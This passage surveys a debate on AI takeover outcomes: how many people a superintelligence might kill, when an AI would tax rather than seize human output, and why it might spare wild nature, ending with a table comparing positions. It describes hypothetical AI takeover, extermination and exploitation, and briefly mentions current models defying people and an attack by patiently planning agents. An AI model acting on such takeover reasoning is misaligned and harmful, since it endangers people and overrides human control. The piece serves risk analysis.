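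In a reply to Greenblatt's notes, Levin argues that a superintelligence would probably kill either few or no people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63 per cent chance that it kills under 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and an 8 per cent chance of anything in between. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50 per cent.

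Levin's main reason is that people would fight back desperately if they saw that the oceans were going to boil. They would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die merely as a by-product, the AI would have to care enough to disarm people without killing them, but too little to avoid killing them later. Levin thinks few AIs would fall in that range.

He also expects human defences to fail suddenly. Hospitals, armies, power grids and supply chains can keep deaths low while they work, but deaths may rise sharply once they collapse. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Electronics can survive in many climates that people can't, so an AI that changed the climate for its own purposes could easily make it lethal to everyone.

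The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers on one aircraft experience much the same impact, whereas heat and famine would reach some countries long before others. Rapid growth strengthens the point about climate. An industry that doubled every year would grow from 1,200 to 12,000 terawatts in a little over three years, so people would have only that long to stop it before a runaway greenhouse became possible.

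Levin also doubts that a dangerous AI would calculate its losses so carefully. He says that when current models defy people, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a malicious role. Such an AI might do enormous damage even when it would lose almost nothing by holding back. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit his description well, because those agents planned patiently for a purpose.

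### When buying beats taking

An AI that doesn't care about people may still have a reason to pay them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that wants zinc and people who own it. Buying zinc is better for the AI than stealing it if people would punish the theft. The threat works only if punishing the AI leaves people better off than letting it steal.

Once the AI is too strong to punish, it has no reason to pay for zinc that people have already produced. But it may take only part, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. The AI compares S, what it gets by taking everything in the first year, with T, what it could take every year while leaving people able to produce. After it has taken everything once, it gets only a smaller amount, s, in each later year. It takes the smaller yearly share when

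δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is how much it values a gain next year relative to the same gain now. With S at 100, T at 40 and s at 10, δ must be at least 60/90, or 0.67. A patient AI would tax people, and an impatient one would ruin them. The same inequality applies if people can flee to a rival AI that takes less.

Even an AI with only one chance to take something can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. Thompson finds that if people refuse to produce more than they need, a sufficiently patient AI would pay them in advance. He also warns that building AIs with short-term goals could backfire, because they would have less reason to leave anything for later. Gallow's milk-fetching agent, for example, would have no reason to conserve resources.

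Thompson treats pollution as a form of taking. A patient AI would limit pollution to a sustainable level, because people who are ill or short of food produce less. This would protect clean air and farmland around the people whose output the AI wanted, but not a reef or a desert that contributed nothing to that output.

The model assumes that human output remains worth having, and it doesn't give the AI the option of replacing people with something more productive. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to take that option. The land that supports one person could supply about 1.05 million kilowatt-hours a year as a solar farm. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would be worth $105,000, compared with average economic output of roughly $14,000 per person. Adding so much electricity would lower its price, and the panels would cost money, but people's output would still have to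 be worth far more to the AI than it is to today's economy to match the value of the solar farm.

Being useful to machines therefore protects people less as the machines become more independent. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a similar pattern in AI systems that people restore after failures. If people preferentially restore the AIs that treat them well, an AI can improve its chances of being restored by treating people well. This incentive disappears when the AIs can restore themselves, or when there are too many of them for people to look after.

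Greenblatt is more hopeful that an AI would spare people because of what others might offer in return. It might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive, or cooperate with distant agents it could never contact, expecting them to do the same. He puts the chance that such trade would provide enough incentive at about 75 per cent, if the AI cares about these deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Soares thinks an AI might at most store scans of human brains to sell, and doubts that distant buyers would choose humanity over everything else they could want. Stored scans would be easier to trade than a living planet, so even a successful deal might not preserve the Earth's forests.

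### Reasons to keep wild nature

Writers on AI takeover have said much more about why an AI might spare people than about why it might spare wild nature. One possible reason to spare nature is to learn from it. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions the value of people for science, and the same reasoning applies to ecosystems, which contain the results of billions of years of evolution.

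Much of that knowledge would fit in a small store, however. If there are 10 million species of plants, animals and fungi, with an average genome of a billion letters at two bits each, all of their genomes would take

10^7 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 2 × 10^16 bits

or 2.5 million gigabytes, which fits in a few racks of equipment. An AI that wanted only this information could collect samples and then clear the land. It would have to want to study how living ecosystems change, over a long time and in many places, before curiosity protected much wilderness. Even then, it might keep a few reserves and run simulations of the rest.

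Training might give an AI a more lasting reason to spare the Earth. Another commenter on Soares's post thinks AIs trained on human culture are likely to learn respect for the boundaries of beings whose interests matter morally, possibly including animals. Such an AI would leave those beings alone because they already existed, even if it would never have chosen to create them. This would protect animals better than plants or landscapes, which have no interests on most moral views. But concern for animals could also lead an AI to change nature, for instance by removing predators or parasites.

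An AI could also absorb people's admiration for wild places and come to value wilderness for its own sake. Of the three motives, this would protect the most if the AI valued wilderness as it is. If the AI would give up a billionth of its resources for an undamaged Earth, it could spend more than the three years that Greenblatt allows for sparing it. If it preferred a tidier or more fertile wilderness, it might cover the Sahara with forest and destroy the desert's species.

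### What each position predicts

These authors mostly discuss people, so several entries for oceans and wild land are inferences from their arguments rather than forecasts they made. Nobody in the debate treats the AI in the last row as the likely case.

| Position | Oceans and climate | Wild land | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares: the AI is indifferent | Change as far as industry finds useful, or freeze if it takes the sunlight | The AI uses it for energy, materials and room | All die |
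| Christiano: a tiny motive may be enough | Stay livable if the AI accepts a short delay; a race could ruin them | Survives mainly where people's habitat needs it | About an even chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt: the cheapest kinds of restraint are the likeliest | May be ruined even if people live | May disappear while people live in shelters | About half die on average; extinction about 25 per cent likely |
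| Levin: people win early or lose completely | Little change if people win; otherwise whatever machines can tolerate | Same as for oceans and climate | Very few die, or nearly all |
| Thompson: a patient AI lives off human output | Pollution stays low enough for people to keep producing | Safe only where production depends on it | Most live, but the AI takes part of what they make |
| An AI that values wilderness as it is | Stay close to their present state | Most survives | Depends on whether the AI also values people |
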